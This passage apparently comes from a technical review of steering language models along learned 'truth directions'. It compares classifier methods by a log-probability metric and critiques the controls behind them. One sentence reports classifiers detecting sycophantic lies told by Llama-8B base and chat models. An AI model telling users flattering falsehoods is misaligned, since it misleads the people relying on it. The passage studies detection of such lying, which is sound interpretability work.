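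The evidence for either is weak. The effects are small, there is only one general direction, and Ying and colleagues report no random-direction control and only one sign and strength of steering. Steering along a random direction at the same layer might also raise or lower the log-probability difference by 0.05. Most of the specific directions agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but some of them come from similar datasets of facts, so they aren't 14 independent results.

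If these results carry over to ITI, a direction learned from common misconceptions could beat random directions but help with only some factual questions. Post-training might also affect how far the direction transfers. In Llama-8B, classifiers trained on factual and similar data detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base model but only 0.59 in the chat model. This is one possible reason ITI transferred in a base model and not in a chat model, though not a strong one, because transfer between different kinds of factual statement remained good in the chat models.

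### Testing whether steering favours the correct answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a test for whether a direction affects true answers in particular or shifts the model's predictions in general. They ran it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings.

They split each statement before its final part, for example after "The city of Riga is located in". At one layer, they moved the activation of the last token before the split along a truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. They measured how each push changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. The effect specific to the correct ending is

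$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}}),$$

where Δ is the change in log-probability and the sign shows which way they pushed. Suppose the forward push raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.3 and the backward push lowers it by 0.2, while the random ending changes by 0.1 and 0. Then β₃ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Disturbance that has the same effect in both directions cancels out.

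Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared directions from four kinds of classifier: the mean difference; TTPD, which learns separate directions for truth and negation; a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the classes; and their own method, sAwMIL. sAwMIL examines every token in a statement and distinguishes true, false and "neither". The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as cities that don't exist.

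The table gives the average size of β₃, divided by the residual variation in each experiment, for pushes of 1 and 3 standard deviations of the classifier's scores. The last column shows in how many combinations of model and dataset the larger push had a significant effect.

| Direction | Effect at 1 SD | Effect at 3 SD | Significant at 3 SD (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.07 | 0.16 | 24 |
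| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.33 | 34 |
| TTPD | 0.33 | 0.41 | 40 |
| sAwMIL | 0.35 | 0.44 | 41 |

The mean difference, ITI's default, had the weakest effect. Li and colleagues found the opposite, as did Sadeghi and Becker later. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed a single token, whereas ITI steers every token of the answer. They also scaled the pushes by the spread of each classifier's scores rather than by KL divergence, so the push along the mean difference may have been weaker.

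The mean-difference classifier also failed a test without steering. It often labelled statements about invented places and medicines as true or false with high confidence, even with a procedure that let it abstain. Its direction must therefore partly reflect something other than whether the model has information supporting the statement.

A more basic problem is that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure effect size by the absolute value of β₃, so a direction that made correct endings less likely would score as well as one that made them more likely. They also count significant effects of either sign. A useless direction would get an average effect above zero, and with thousands of statements per dataset, even a small accidental effect could be significant. Their control uses random endings, not random directions, so it doesn't show how often a random direction would produce a significant effect.

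The random ending is also an easy comparison, because a direction that made the model more likely to name any country would favour "Latvia" over a random string of tokens without representing truth. Ying and colleagues use wrong answers of the same kind as the correct one, which are a better choice. In the Riga example, the test would compare "Latvia" with "Estonia", keep the sign of β₃, and apply the same analysis to 99 random directions at equal KL divergence.
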